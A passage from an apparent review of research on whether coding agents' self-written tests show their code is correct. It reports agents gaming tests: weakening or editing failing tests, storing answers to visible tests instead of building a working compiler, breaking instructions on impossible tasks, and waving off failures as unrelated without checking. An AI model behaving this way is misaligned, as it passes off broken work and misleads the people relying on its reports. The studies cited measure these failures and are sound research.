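Mutants are artificial, so a stricter check is whether tests detect bugs that programmers made. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used 29 historical bugs from Python projects. A test detected a bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. Tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 bugs (69.0%), while the human tests detected 5 (17.2%).

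Average code coverage was similar, at 84.8% of lines for the human tests and 88.5% for the model's tests, across a larger set of 52 tasks that included the 29 bugs. Test suites with similar coverage can therefore differ greatly in how many faults they catch.

The fourfold difference is much weaker evidence about whether models are better testers than people. The model received information about each bug, including its description and the patch that fixed it, so it could aim a test at a known fault. The human tests were general-purpose ones, written before the bug came to light or without reference to it. Vathana and colleagues say that the model's advantage disappears without this information, and an agent testing a program it has just written has no such patch.

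The comparison also depends on which human-written tests are included. Every bug in the set had to come with at least one failing test, so including those tests would have given the human-written tests a much higher score.

### Inputs that the tests leave out

Shi and colleagues looked for specific gaps in the tests instead of computing one overall score. Four models, each prompted in four ways, wrote 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. The researchers checked whether the tests used unusual inputs, reached less common paths through the code, and detected changes to the results.

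The models nearly always tested both true and false inputs, with average coverage above 93%. They were much less likely to test a missing value, or null in Java (34.8% of the cases where it applied), an empty input (38.8%) or a negative number (23.8%). With similar gaps, tests for the URL shortener would cover an ordinary web address but not a blank one.

The tests checked error-handling code even less. Shi and colleagues altered the blocks that run when something goes wrong and looked at whether any test detected the changes. The tests scored 0.100 for these blocks on a scale from 0 to 1. The same gaps appeared in a comparison set of 700 simpler functions, so complexity doesn't fully explain them.

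In the pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues studied, tests also never ran 81.0% of the lines that agents had added inside Python's error-handling blocks. The Java figure was 86.0%, but it is based on only 43 lines.

Human tests also have gaps of this kind, and may have more. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's. A program searched the Python files for five types of unusual input: a missing value, an empty collection, an empty string, zero and minus one. Agents' files contained an average of 0.62 of these types, and human files 0.32.

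This result is compatible with the gaps Shi and colleagues found. Agents tried nearly twice as many of the five types as people did, but their files still contained fewer than one type on average. The search also misses empty lists stored in variables and counts zeros that have nothing to do with boundaries.

Agents' files also had more signs of flakiness, meaning that a test might pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. The search looked for signs such as reading a file or checking the current time, and found 0.41 per agent file and 0.30 per human file. These signs don't prove that a test is flaky. For example, the URL shortener's expired-link test uses the current time but subtracts a full day, so it gives the same result whenever it runs.

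### Wrong expected results

Agents' tests usually compare the result with a specific value. Jhanglani and colleagues classed such checks as strong, and found that 85.4% of agents' checks in the pull requests were strong, slightly below the 88.1% for people. A weak check might only confirm that there is a result. But a check for a specific value can still miss an error. In the URL shortener, a check for status 200 passed when the response was an error message.

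Shi and colleagues tested the checks more directly by changing what each function returned and seeing whether the tests failed. The tests caught most changes, but were weaker at checking an object's individual properties and the errors a function should raise. For example, a test might confirm that the program returned a user account without checking whose it was.

In the same study, 19.7% of the tests didn't run successfully because of problems such as compilation and runtime errors. Incorrect expected results accounted for 15.6% of test failures. These mistakes were found because the test disagreed with the existing function, which the study treated as correct. If the function had contained the same mistake, the test would have passed.

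Pasternak and colleagues examined the work logs from 675 Codex runs on 225 projects and found agents keeping this kind of test. In 75 runs (11.1%), the final suite kept at least one badly chosen expected result. Sometimes Codex identified the program's behaviour as wrong but wrote a test that required it. In other cases, it accepted whatever the program returned for malformed input, or weakened a check until it no longer tested the intended behaviour.

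The logs also help explain the gaps in coverage. In 103 runs (15.3%), Codex left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped behaviour that it could have tested. In 376 runs (55.7%), it ran the tests and repaired them until they passed, but there was no sign that it had measured which parts of the program they covered. In a trial on 41 projects, a prompt that warned Codex about these problems improved most of the scores but led to slightly more redundant tests.

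## Whether passing self-written tests predicts correct behaviour

An agent usually stops when its own tests pass, so those passing tests are often the only evidence provided that the finished program works. Gaps in the tests weaken this evidence. Researchers can measure how much by recording whether the agent's tests passed and then running hidden tests on the same code.

### A feature that grows in stages

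*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with ten current agents. Its 73 tasks come from the histories of 53 open-source projects, and each task follows one feature through two to ten stages. In one task, the first stage adds a function that starts a run and returns its identifier, the second adds one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and the third lets runs take files as input. The agent builds each stage on its own earlier code.

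At each stage, the agent receives a description of the required behaviour and a contract listing the names, inputs, constants and error messages that other code relies on. It can write and run its own tests. When it declares the stage finished, one set of hidden tests checks the new behaviour and another checks that existing behaviour still works. The agent never sees the results. It then receives the next specification and continues from its existing code.

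The agents passed both sets of tests at the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3% respectively.

Three models read the agents' work logs and labelled the result of the last test command in each stage. One of the researchers independently labelled a sample and agreed with the models 91% of the time. The last test command passed in 73.8% of the 2,630 stages. Of the stages where it passed, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

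The last command could have included tests already in the project. But older tests can't check a feature that didn't exist when they were written, so any tests of the new behaviour had to come mainly from the agent.

### What a pass is worth

The next table applies these percentages to 1,000 stages. "Correct" means that the code passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour.

| Agent's last test run | Correct code | Wrong code | All stages |
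|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 389 | 349 | 738 |
| Failed, missing or unclear | 115 | 147 | 262 |
| Total | 504 | 496 | 1,000 |

The agent's tests passed for 389 of the 504 correct stages (77%) and for 349 of the 496 wrong ones (70%). Dividing one share by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass points to correct code:

*likelihood ratio = share of correct code that passes ÷ share of wrong code that passes*

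*0.772 ÷ 0.704 ≈ 1.10*

Correct code was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to pass its self-written tests as wrong code was. A ratio of 1 would mean that passing gave no information about whether the code was correct.

The ratio also shows how far a pass should change someone's mind. If the odds are the chance that the code is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong, then

*odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio*

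Without the agent's test results, the odds that its code is correct in this benchmark are 0.504 ÷ 0.496, or about even. If the code passes, a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises the chance that it is correct from 50.4% to 52.7%. A ratio of 3 would raise it to 75%, and a ratio of 10 to 91%. Reaching 95% would require a ratio of about 19, which a test suite could achieve by passing 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones.

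A failing run was also weak evidence that the code was wrong. Stages that ended with a failing run still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time, so failing runs occurred only about 1.2 times as often on wrong code as on correct code.

Controlling for difficulty doesn't seem to reveal a stronger relationship between passing self-written tests and correctness. When Wang and colleagues compared agents working on the same stage of the same task, 52.9% passed the hidden tests after passing their own tests and 47.9% after failing them. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures across all its stages were 68.6% and 68.1%, so its own test results barely predicted whether its code was correct.

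### Testing every requirement

Some of the passing runs came from tests that covered only part of the specification, so the three models also labelled whether the agent's checks tested every acceptance criterion (each item in the stage's list of required behaviour). The checks tested every criterion in 68.4% of stages, and 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests. Of the stages where the checks tested only some criteria, 42.1% passed.

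The gap of about 12 points remained when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage. They therefore learned more from whether the tests covered every criterion than from whether the last run passed. Careful agents may write both broader tests and better code, so the gap doesn't prove that broader testing improved the code.

Even so, 45% of the stages with checks on every criterion failed the hidden tests. Many of these had inherited an error from an earlier stage. In the other 239, the agent had started from sound code, checked every criterion and passed its own tests. Faulty logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these 239 failures, and missed cases or partly implemented behaviour caused another 24.3%. A test can cover the right requirement but check for the wrong result, as happened with the microblog's 280-character limit.

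### Failures that agents dismissed

In 367 stages, the agent stopped even though its last test run had failed. In 321 of these (87.5%), it said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it started.

This explanation is sometimes right, and it is easy to check by running the same test on the code as it stood when the stage began. Agents did this in only 23 of the 321 cases. A report that gives the number of failing tests should therefore also give the agent's reason for ignoring them and say whether anyone checked it.

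### Building on an earlier mistake

Whether the previous stage was correct predicted an agent's success at the next stage much better than the agent's own tests did. Agents passed the next stage's hidden tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a correct stage, but only 22.6% of the time after a failed one.

| Previous stage | All following stages that passed hidden tests, % | Those whose own last test run passed, % |
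|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.2 | 71.3 |
| Failed | 22.6 | 24.5 |

In both rows, a passing self-test raises the chance that the code is correct by no more than two percentage points, with likelihood ratios of about 1.05 and 1.1. After a failed stage, three quarters of the passes were false, mainly because more of the code was wrong. The tests were not much worse at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code there, although Wang and colleagues describe them as least reliable at that point.

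Agents seldom went back to test earlier stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, which suggests that errors were harder to find than to fix.

### Chains of 20 requests

In BOBA, Cuadron and Gupta tested smaller changes in longer sequences. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The typical request corresponds to a 73-line change in the original project, compared with 426 lines for a FeatureArc stage. Each request starts a new conversation, so the code is the agent's only record of its earlier work. Hidden tests run after every request, but the agent isn't told the results or that the requests form a chain.

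The ten models completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests. An unrepaired mistake also counts against later requests, so these rates are lower than the agents' success rate of about 95% on sound code. On average, 51% of chains ended with every hidden test passing. Only 39% did so without missing a request or breaking an earlier test.

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. When the local run passed, 8.3% of submissions failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. The local run had passed for 59% of the failed submissions, and the reported rates imply that it had also passed for about 61% of the correct ones. A passing local run therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, close to FeatureArc's, although these agents made far fewer mistakes.

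Many of these runs used the project's existing tests. In a sample of 600 submissions from earlier runs with five models, agents had written a test before only 22% of the failed submissions and 10% of the accepted ones. The ratio of 1.04 therefore measures local testing in general.

One chain shows that code can pass every test the model sees and still be wrong. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that give a Python function extra behaviour. Two of them had to register a command even when used alone, and GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 asked that all three also work together on one function. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and decided that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It rewrote them so that those two no longer worked alone. All 41 application tests it could see passed, as did the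 hidden test for request 9, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed.

In another chain, two of the visible tests were out of date. Request 2 required a named block of text to be printed without a colon after the name, and Claude Fable 5 wrote code that did this, but the two tests predated the request and still expected the colon. At request 4, the agent saw both tests fail and confirmed that they had also failed before it started, a check that agents in FeatureArc usually skipped. It then put the colon back "so all tests pass" and reported 87 passing tests, but the change broke two hidden tests.

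### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then ran the chains again with one change. Whenever hidden tests failed after any request except the last, the agent received the specification again and a message that external verification had failed, without details of what was wrong. It had one attempt at a repair before the next request arrived.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and the 95% interval excluded zero for seven of the ten models. With the message, the models repaired 28–60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, compared with 8–30% without it. The agents could therefore correct many of their mistakes once they knew that something was wrong, which they had not learned from their own tests.

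The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test, probably because the agent had to fix code it no longer remembered writing.

Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating the bare message. In an earlier version of the experiment, which kept each chain in one conversation, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its mistakes after the bare message and 46% when the message named the failing tests. GPT-5.6 needed about three more rounds of the bare message to reach a similar rate. Kimi K3's results were similar.

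False alarms rarely broke correct work in that version. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed, about 98% of the resulting repair attempts left it passing. However, the agents usually changed something, which wasted time and money.

### Test suites written without seeing the code

An agent that can rewrite its own tests, as Code-L2MAC could, may pass them just by making the code and the tests agree. Cuadron and Gupta prevented this in a smaller experiment with four models. Each model wrote eight test suites for one request in each project, working from the specification alone. The researchers then ran the suites on the developers' correct code and on wrong implementations of the same request.

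| Model | Suites that accepted the correct code, % | Suites that rejected wrong code, % (95% interval) | Projects with wrong code to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9 | 13.0 (1.0–28.9) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5 | 68.5 (42.5–92.7) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1 | 50.8 (23.3–78.3) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2 | 83.5 (67.0–97.5) | 20 |

Test suites from three of the four models rejected the correct code more often than they accepted it. This can happen even when most of the tests are right, because a single mistaken test can make a suite reject a correct program. If a suite had 20 independent tests, each right 95% of the time, it would accept correct code only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

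The rejection rates for wrong code are much less certain because they cover only projects where the same model had produced a wrong implementation, between 7 and 20 per model. GPT-5.6's suites, for example, might reject anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of wrong programs. The acceptance rates come from a larger set of projects, so a likelihood ratio calculated from both is only rough. It is about 2.6 for GLM-5.2 and 0.6 for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5's suites seemed more likely to pass wrong code than correct code, but with only seven projects, that could easily be chance.

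In BOBA's review experiment, reviewers could see the code, but even the best reviewer wrote tests that the correct version passed and the wrong version failed in only 12.8% of pairs.

### Asking for more tests, or fewer

If self-written tests help agents find their mistakes, agents that write more tests should solve more tasks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, looked for this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from 12 Python projects. An agent edits the existing code to fix each problem, and it succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests.

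Models that wrote tests more often didn't solve more problems. GPT-5.2 created a test file in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the problems, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also told two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none, then compared each with its own earlier results.

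| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent changed its behaviour as asked, % | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2 | 359 | 359 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8 | 371 | 366 | −3.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0 | 317 | 304 | −49.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6 | 300 | 291 | −32.9 |

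None of the differences in the number of problems solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 problems both times, but each set included 27 problems that the other did not. Each model attempted each problem only once per instruction, so some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the tests helped. Both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer problems, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests and try out code without saving a test file. An agent that builds a program from nothing has no existing tests to run, so self-written ones may matter more there. The clearest result is that Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as much text when it wrote no tests.

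What the test files contained helps explain why they made so little difference. Across five models, the files had 44,196 statements that print a value and only 8,796 assertions, which check a value against an expected one. Printing a value can help an agent understand the code, but it doesn't test whether the value is correct, so a file that only prints values passes whenever it runs without crashing.

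In *Beyond Code Generation*, a survey of software development with agents, Bhati (2026) cites an earlier version of this study and concludes that "test volume is a poor assurance metric". The four instruction experiments support that conclusion and are also a reason to distrust L2MAC's count of passing tests.

### When the hidden tests may be at fault

All these comparisons assume the hidden tests are correct. If the hidden tests often rejected correct code, self-written tests would look less informative than they are. Bhati reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that a leading model didn't consistently solve. It found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. The same faults were present under both of Chen and colleagues' instructions, so they can't explain a difference between the two, but they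 could help hide one.

BOBA also has some faulty tests. A model judge examined all 4,787 failed requests, and a second model reran 1,733 that the first had blamed on the benchmark or left unexplained. The second model confirmed that the hidden test was too strict or conflicted with the specification in 795 cases, about 17% of all failures. These labels are rough, since two judges chose the same cause only 55% of the time in an earlier check.

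Wang and colleagues report that 1,304 FeatureArc stages failed the hidden tests of new behaviour, 236 of them because the tests wouldn't compile with the agent's code. The agent was responsible for 228 of these 236 failures. In about 140 of the 228 (61.4%), the code didn't match the interface, for example because a name was missing or a function took the wrong type of input.

Counting an interface mismatch as a failure isn't necessarily unfair, even though the mismatch may be weak evidence of whether the underlying feature works. The agents had written specifications, and 44.1% of the missing names were in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% in an earlier one. The objection that this is unfair is stronger for the remaining quarter or so, which were in neither.

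It is possible to calculate how much these cases could matter. Suppose that the code was correct in all 236 stages where the tests wouldn't compile, and that the agent's own tests had passed in every one. This is the most favourable assumption for self-written tests. The likelihood ratio would then be

*(1,259 ÷ 1,562) ÷ (682 ÷ 1,068) ≈ 1.26*

Passing self-written tests would raise the chance that the code is correct from 59% to 65%, so compilation failures can't be the main reason that these tests predict correctness so poorly.

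Unclear specifications could still explain failures in code that compiled. To check this, one of the researchers randomly sampled 60 stages in which the agent had started from sound code, tested every criterion and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden tests. For each stage, the researcher looked for the basis of the first expected result that the code didn't meet. A specification stated the result outright in 34 stages. The result followed from the specifications in 12 stages and from code already in the project in the other 14.

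The check found no unsupported expectations in 60 stages, so the true rate among such stages is probably below about 5%. The researchers had already removed five tasks whose hidden tests required unspecified behaviour, so a benchmark without that screening would probably have a higher rate. The check also depends on one person's judgment, especially for the 14 expectations that an agent had to infer from existing code.

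## What happens when the agent works towards the score

Code-L2MAC had access to two of its four scores while it was working, because GPT-4 received its syntax errors and failing tests to repair. When GPT-4 declared a step complete, the syntax checker and the tests ran again, and under the published procedure the next step began only once they found no errors or failures. Holt and colleagues then reported static errors and passing tests as results.

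These checks are useful for repair because a specific failure shows the agent where to look. They are much less useful for grading because the repair loop pushes every finished program towards the same score. If good and bad programs both end with zero errors, the error count doesn't help tell them apart.

Code-L2MAC's published results look much like this, with no static errors on any task and failing tests only on the microblog, where the average was 0.8 over ten runs. That average and its interval are possible only if one run had six failing tests, another had two and the other eight had none. The number of errors before the first repair, or the number of repairs needed, would have been more informative.

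### Four ways to make a failing test pass

GPT-4's prompt also included the instruction to "feel free to overwrite and change the tests when they are incorrect". This is sensible, since self-written tests are often wrong, but it lets an agent resolve a test failure by changing either the code or the test.

Suppose that the program and a test disagree about a post of exactly 280 characters, the longest that the microblog should allow.

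| Program before | Test before | What the agent changes | Outcome | Program afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the post | Expects acceptance | The program | Repaired program | Correct |
| Accepts the post | Expects rejection | The test | Corrected test | Correct |
| Rejects the post | Expects acceptance | The test | Weakened test | Wrong |
| Accepts the post | Expects rejection | The program | New fault | Wrong |

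The change in each row makes one failing test pass, so each raises the score by the same amount. Claude Fable 5 introduced a fault this way when it restored a colon to make two outdated tests pass.

An agent can also weaken a test without reversing it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a constructed case in which a test file requires two different answers, 784 and 576, for the same input. The right answer is 784, so the check for 576 should be corrected. Someone instead loosens that check to accept either number, and the tests pass. In the replayed session that opens the case, the model Qwen3-14B ran the tests and reported a pass without opening the change log, which would have shown that the test file had changed.

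Agents can have legitimate reasons to edit test files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) studied four coding agents, which edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected in tasks that ask for new tests. The agents removed 101 lines that checked a result, but an agent's version of the tests never passed while the project's original tests failed. Rerunning the original tests is therefore a better way to detect weakened tests than counting edits.

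*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a large comparison of pull requests from everyday projects, found that agents add checks more often than developers do when they modify tests, but its data were inconclusive on whether agents also weaken tests more often.

### How much test feedback helps

In *RepoZero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing software in another programming language, and found that test feedback can improve the programs considerably. Their test-and-repair loop, ACE (Agentic Code-Test Evolution), uses two agents. One writes the program. The other invents test inputs, runs the original software on them to get the expected results, and compares these with the new program's output. Any errors go back to the first agent for repair.

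The table shows the share of Python-to-JavaScript tasks that two agent systems solved using DeepSeek V3.1. A task counts as solved only if the JavaScript program's output matches the Python original's on test cases kept outside the agent's loop.

| Rounds of testing and repair | OpenHands, % | Mini-SWE-Agent, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.1 | 43.8 |
| 1 | 36.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 42.9 | 52.1 |

On roughly the hardest third of the tasks, OpenHands's success rate rose from 18.1% to 37.1%. Because the gain appears on withheld cases, the agents must have improved the programs and not just fitted them to the loop's own tests.

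However, the expected results in ACE come from software that already works. An agent that builds something new has to infer the expected results from the specification, and a repair loop that relies on these guesses can achieve much less. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied such a loop on 449 reported problems in Python projects. A model wrote a fix and a test for each problem. If the fix failed the test, the model could revise either one, up to 15 times.

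With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the model-written test on the first attempt, and 179 of these (78%) also passed the hidden tests. The loop got another 22 to pass the model-written test, but only 8 of those (36%) passed the hidden tests. One of the 8 was already correct before the loop, and the loop broke two other correct fixes, so the net gain was only 5 solved problems.

Problems that needed repair were probably harder, which may explain part of the difference between 78% and 36%. But a count of passing tests weights first-time and repaired passes equally.

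The model changed only the code in 18 of the 22 cases, so weakened tests can explain at most 4 of the 14 misleading passes. In one case, which shows no sign of an attempt to cheat, the model had to correct how a web page displayed stored data. The revised code handled the example in the test but showed a blank for data it couldn't convert, where the hidden test expected text.

### When someone else's tests become the target

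An agent can also work towards tests that it didn't write. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programs to build, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could run a visible set of tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination, without adding requirements. The study's main measure is the difference:

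*gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed*

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, so the visible score barely distinguished them. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points with each of the three methods the researchers used to organise its attempts. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each piece worked alone. A query that used all three failed because the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added.

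One supposed C compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, because it contained stored answers to the visible tests instead of a working compiler. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it because its visible score was lower. Choosing between finished versions by a score can therefore distort the result even if the agent never sees that score.

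L2MAC's comparison includes a milder example of such selection, a method called CodeT, which wrote three programs with tests for each task and kept the one that passed the most of its own tests. Its feature coverage on the three tasks was 52.9%, 19.5% and 10.5%. GPT-4 alone scored 53.6%, 19.5% and 11%, so choosing by self-written tests didn't produce programs with more features.

In SpecBench, adding harder visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but increased the gap on the C compiler by 25 points.

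When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits like the stored answers. Most of the failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases. Tests that combine features are also harder, so some gap would probably appear even if the agent had never seen the visible tests. Their term for the whole gap, reward hacking (earning a high score in a way that defeats its purpose), is therefore too broad.

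### Tests that an honest agent cannot pass

To measure deliberate gaming, researchers need tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by altering existing tests to contradict the specification. It told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking these instructions.

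GPT-5 passed 54% of 349 tasks based on real Python projects when the tests had been altered to include two contradictory requirements. It passed only 2.9% of 103 short programming problems that each had one wrong expected result.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates two broad ways to get such a pass: changing the tests and writing code that fits only the visible tests. Comparing the test files before and after the agent's work reveals changed tests, but finding code fitted to the tests takes a code review or tests that the agent hasn't seen. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only stopped agents from changing them but not from writing code fitted to them. Hiding the tests reduced violations to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

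When agents could submit several times and see which tests failed, their average success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but the violation rate on the impossible versions also rose, from 33% to 38%.

Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's violation rate from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger tasks. Giving the model a formal way to stop and ask a person for help reduced GPT-5's rate on the larger tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

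These models are now more than a year old, but some newer ones still behave this way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026), agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and were told not to cheat on the tests. Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule. When agents read a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that didn't read it.

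Agents that could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted broke the rule 94% of the time. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. The same faulty test can therefore measure very different things depending on the model and what the agent knows about its grading.

### Gaming and honest mistakes give the same number

Even passing an impossible task doesn't prove that a model intended to cheat. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred an outdated setting, as the altered test required, and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. A model that reviewed the work logs accepted the explanation. On the larger tasks, models reviewing the logs caught only 42–65% of violations.

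Code-L2MAC's prompt allowed GPT-4 to change tests and instructed it to make them all pass, so changing a test would usually not be cheating. If GPT-4 misread the specification and weakened a sound test, it made a mistake while following its instructions.

The final count alone doesn't show whether an agent gamed the tests deliberately or was mistaken about the expected result. The difference matters for preventing more faults, but not for judging the program, since a fault is equally harmful either way. Clearer rules and a way to report bad tests can reduce deliberate gaming, but they won't correct an agent's mistake about the expected result.

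### Could an agent inflate its feature count?

Feature coverage may have a similar weakness, because the agent and the judge work from the same checklist. L2MAC's planning prompt told GPT-4 to include every requirement and to "feel free to copy directly from it", and asked for a comment on each function's purpose. An agent that follows these instructions will tend to write names and comments that repeat the checklist's wording, even where the code doesn't work. If the judge relies on those words, it will credit too many features, though this is an inference and not a measured effect.

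The nearest evidence comes from Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They asked models to judge correct and incorrect solutions to short programming problems, then made changes that didn't affect what the code did. With the comment "correct code" added, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 34.7% of the incorrect Python programs, up from 19.3%, and 82.8% of the correct ones, up from 64.2%.

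By the measure *J*, the judge was about as good at telling right from wrong as before (0.45 without the comment and 0.48 with it). It had mainly become more lenient, but leniency is enough to raise a feature count. If these rates applied to single features, a program with 20% of its features would score

*0.193 + 0.449 × 0.20 ≈ 28%* without the comment

*0.347 + 0.481 × 0.20 ≈ 44%* with it.

Moon and colleagues found that replacing variable names with random letters also made Claude 3.5 Sonnet accept more wrong programs, so the effect of names is hard to predict. They didn't test names that match items on a feature checklist. A direct test would add stubs named after the missing features and see whether the judge counts more features.

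One method in the L2MAC study, Reflexion, did use a feature count as feedback. GPT-4 counted the features in its own program, wrote down how to improve, and started again, for three attempts in all. Its final feature coverage was 38.8%, 15.2% and 10.2% on the three tasks, below GPT-4 alone each time. The feedback therefore didn't inflate the score, but three attempts by a 2023 model are weak evidence of what a current agent would do with hundreds.

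### Keeping one measure outside the loop

At least one measure's result must be kept from the agent, and nobody should use it to decide when the agent stops or which version to keep. Wang and colleagues met the first condition in FeatureArc by never reporting hidden-test results to the agent.

Hiding a test's details isn't enough if the agent still learns whether its code passed. When Ahmed and colleagues concealed the model-written test and returned only whether the code had passed, 13 of the 18 fixes that passed still failed the separate hidden tests. In Cuadron and Gupta's repair experiment, a failed hidden test also triggered a message to the agent, so a fully independent grade would need another set of tests.

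A developer can also optimize for a score that the agent never sees. If the developer tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best hidden-test score, that score is no longer an independent measure.

Code-L2MAC did not use feature coverage as feedback while it worked. Feature coverage is therefore better evidence than the error count or the number of passing tests, even though GPT-4 usually counted too many features.

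## Tests and comparisons the agent did not write

Tests written by someone else are the obvious measure that the agent can't influence, but a prewritten test assumes an interface that the agent hasn't designed yet. For this reason, Holt and colleagues used a model judge for their main results and tried hand-written tests in a side experiment. Later researchers have found several ways to connect existing tests to a new program, each of which introduces its own errors.

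### Hand-written tests in the L2MAC study

Holt and colleagues wrote tests for the URL shortener and had GPT-4 rewrite them to fit each finished program. The published percentages are consistent with nine tests per program. In one version of the experiment, every method had access to the tests while it worked, and the researchers later changed details such as user IDs so that memorised answers wouldn't pass. In the other version, the methods did not have access to the tests. Self-Refine, one of the methods in the table, has GPT-4 criticise and revise its own output.

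| Method | Feature coverage, tests shown, % | Hand-written tests passed, tests shown, % | Feature coverage, tests not shown, % | Hand-written tests passed, tests not shown, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 25.0 ± 79.6 | 0 | 37.6 ± 13.3 | 20.0 ± 29.9 |
| CodeT | 13.2 ± 42.1 | 11.1 ± 35.4 | 47.1 ± 10.3 | 42.2 ± 31.5 |
| Self-Refine | 30.6 ± 30.7 | 33.3 ± 41.4 | 50.6 ± 16.8 | 46.7 ± 49.2 |
| Reflexion | 30.9 ± 20.8 | 33.3 ± 14.4 | 55.3 ± 18.3 | 37.8 ± 33.2 |
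| Code-L2MAC | 76.5 ± 33.3 | 41.7 ± 54.7 | 89.4 ± 12.0 | 71.1 ± 50.3 |

The two measures had a correlation of 0.695 when the methods had access to the tests and 0.928 when they didn't, which Holt and colleagues take as support for feature coverage. The five averages in the table reproduce both figures, so each correlation is based on only five points. With so few points, the usual 95% interval around 0.695 runs from about −0.5 to 0.98, which includes zero correlation, and the interval around 0.928 runs from about 0.25 to almost 1.

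Feature coverage was also higher than the test pass rate. Code-L2MAC had 76.5% of the features but passed 41.7% of the tests in the first version, and had 89.4% of the features but passed 71.1% of the tests in the second. The intervals are wide because each method had only about five runs, with very different results. The only five results that give both the 71.1% average and its interval are 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0 tests passed out of 9. The first four programs together passed 32 of 36 tests, or 89%, which matches the feature coverage, so the whole gap in the second version comes from the one program that failed every test.

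GPT-4 must have credited that program with at least 13 of the 17 features, because the published average and interval rule out a lower count for any of the five programs. GPT-4 may have missed a fault that stopped the whole program from working, or it may have ported the tests badly, in which case the program could be fine.

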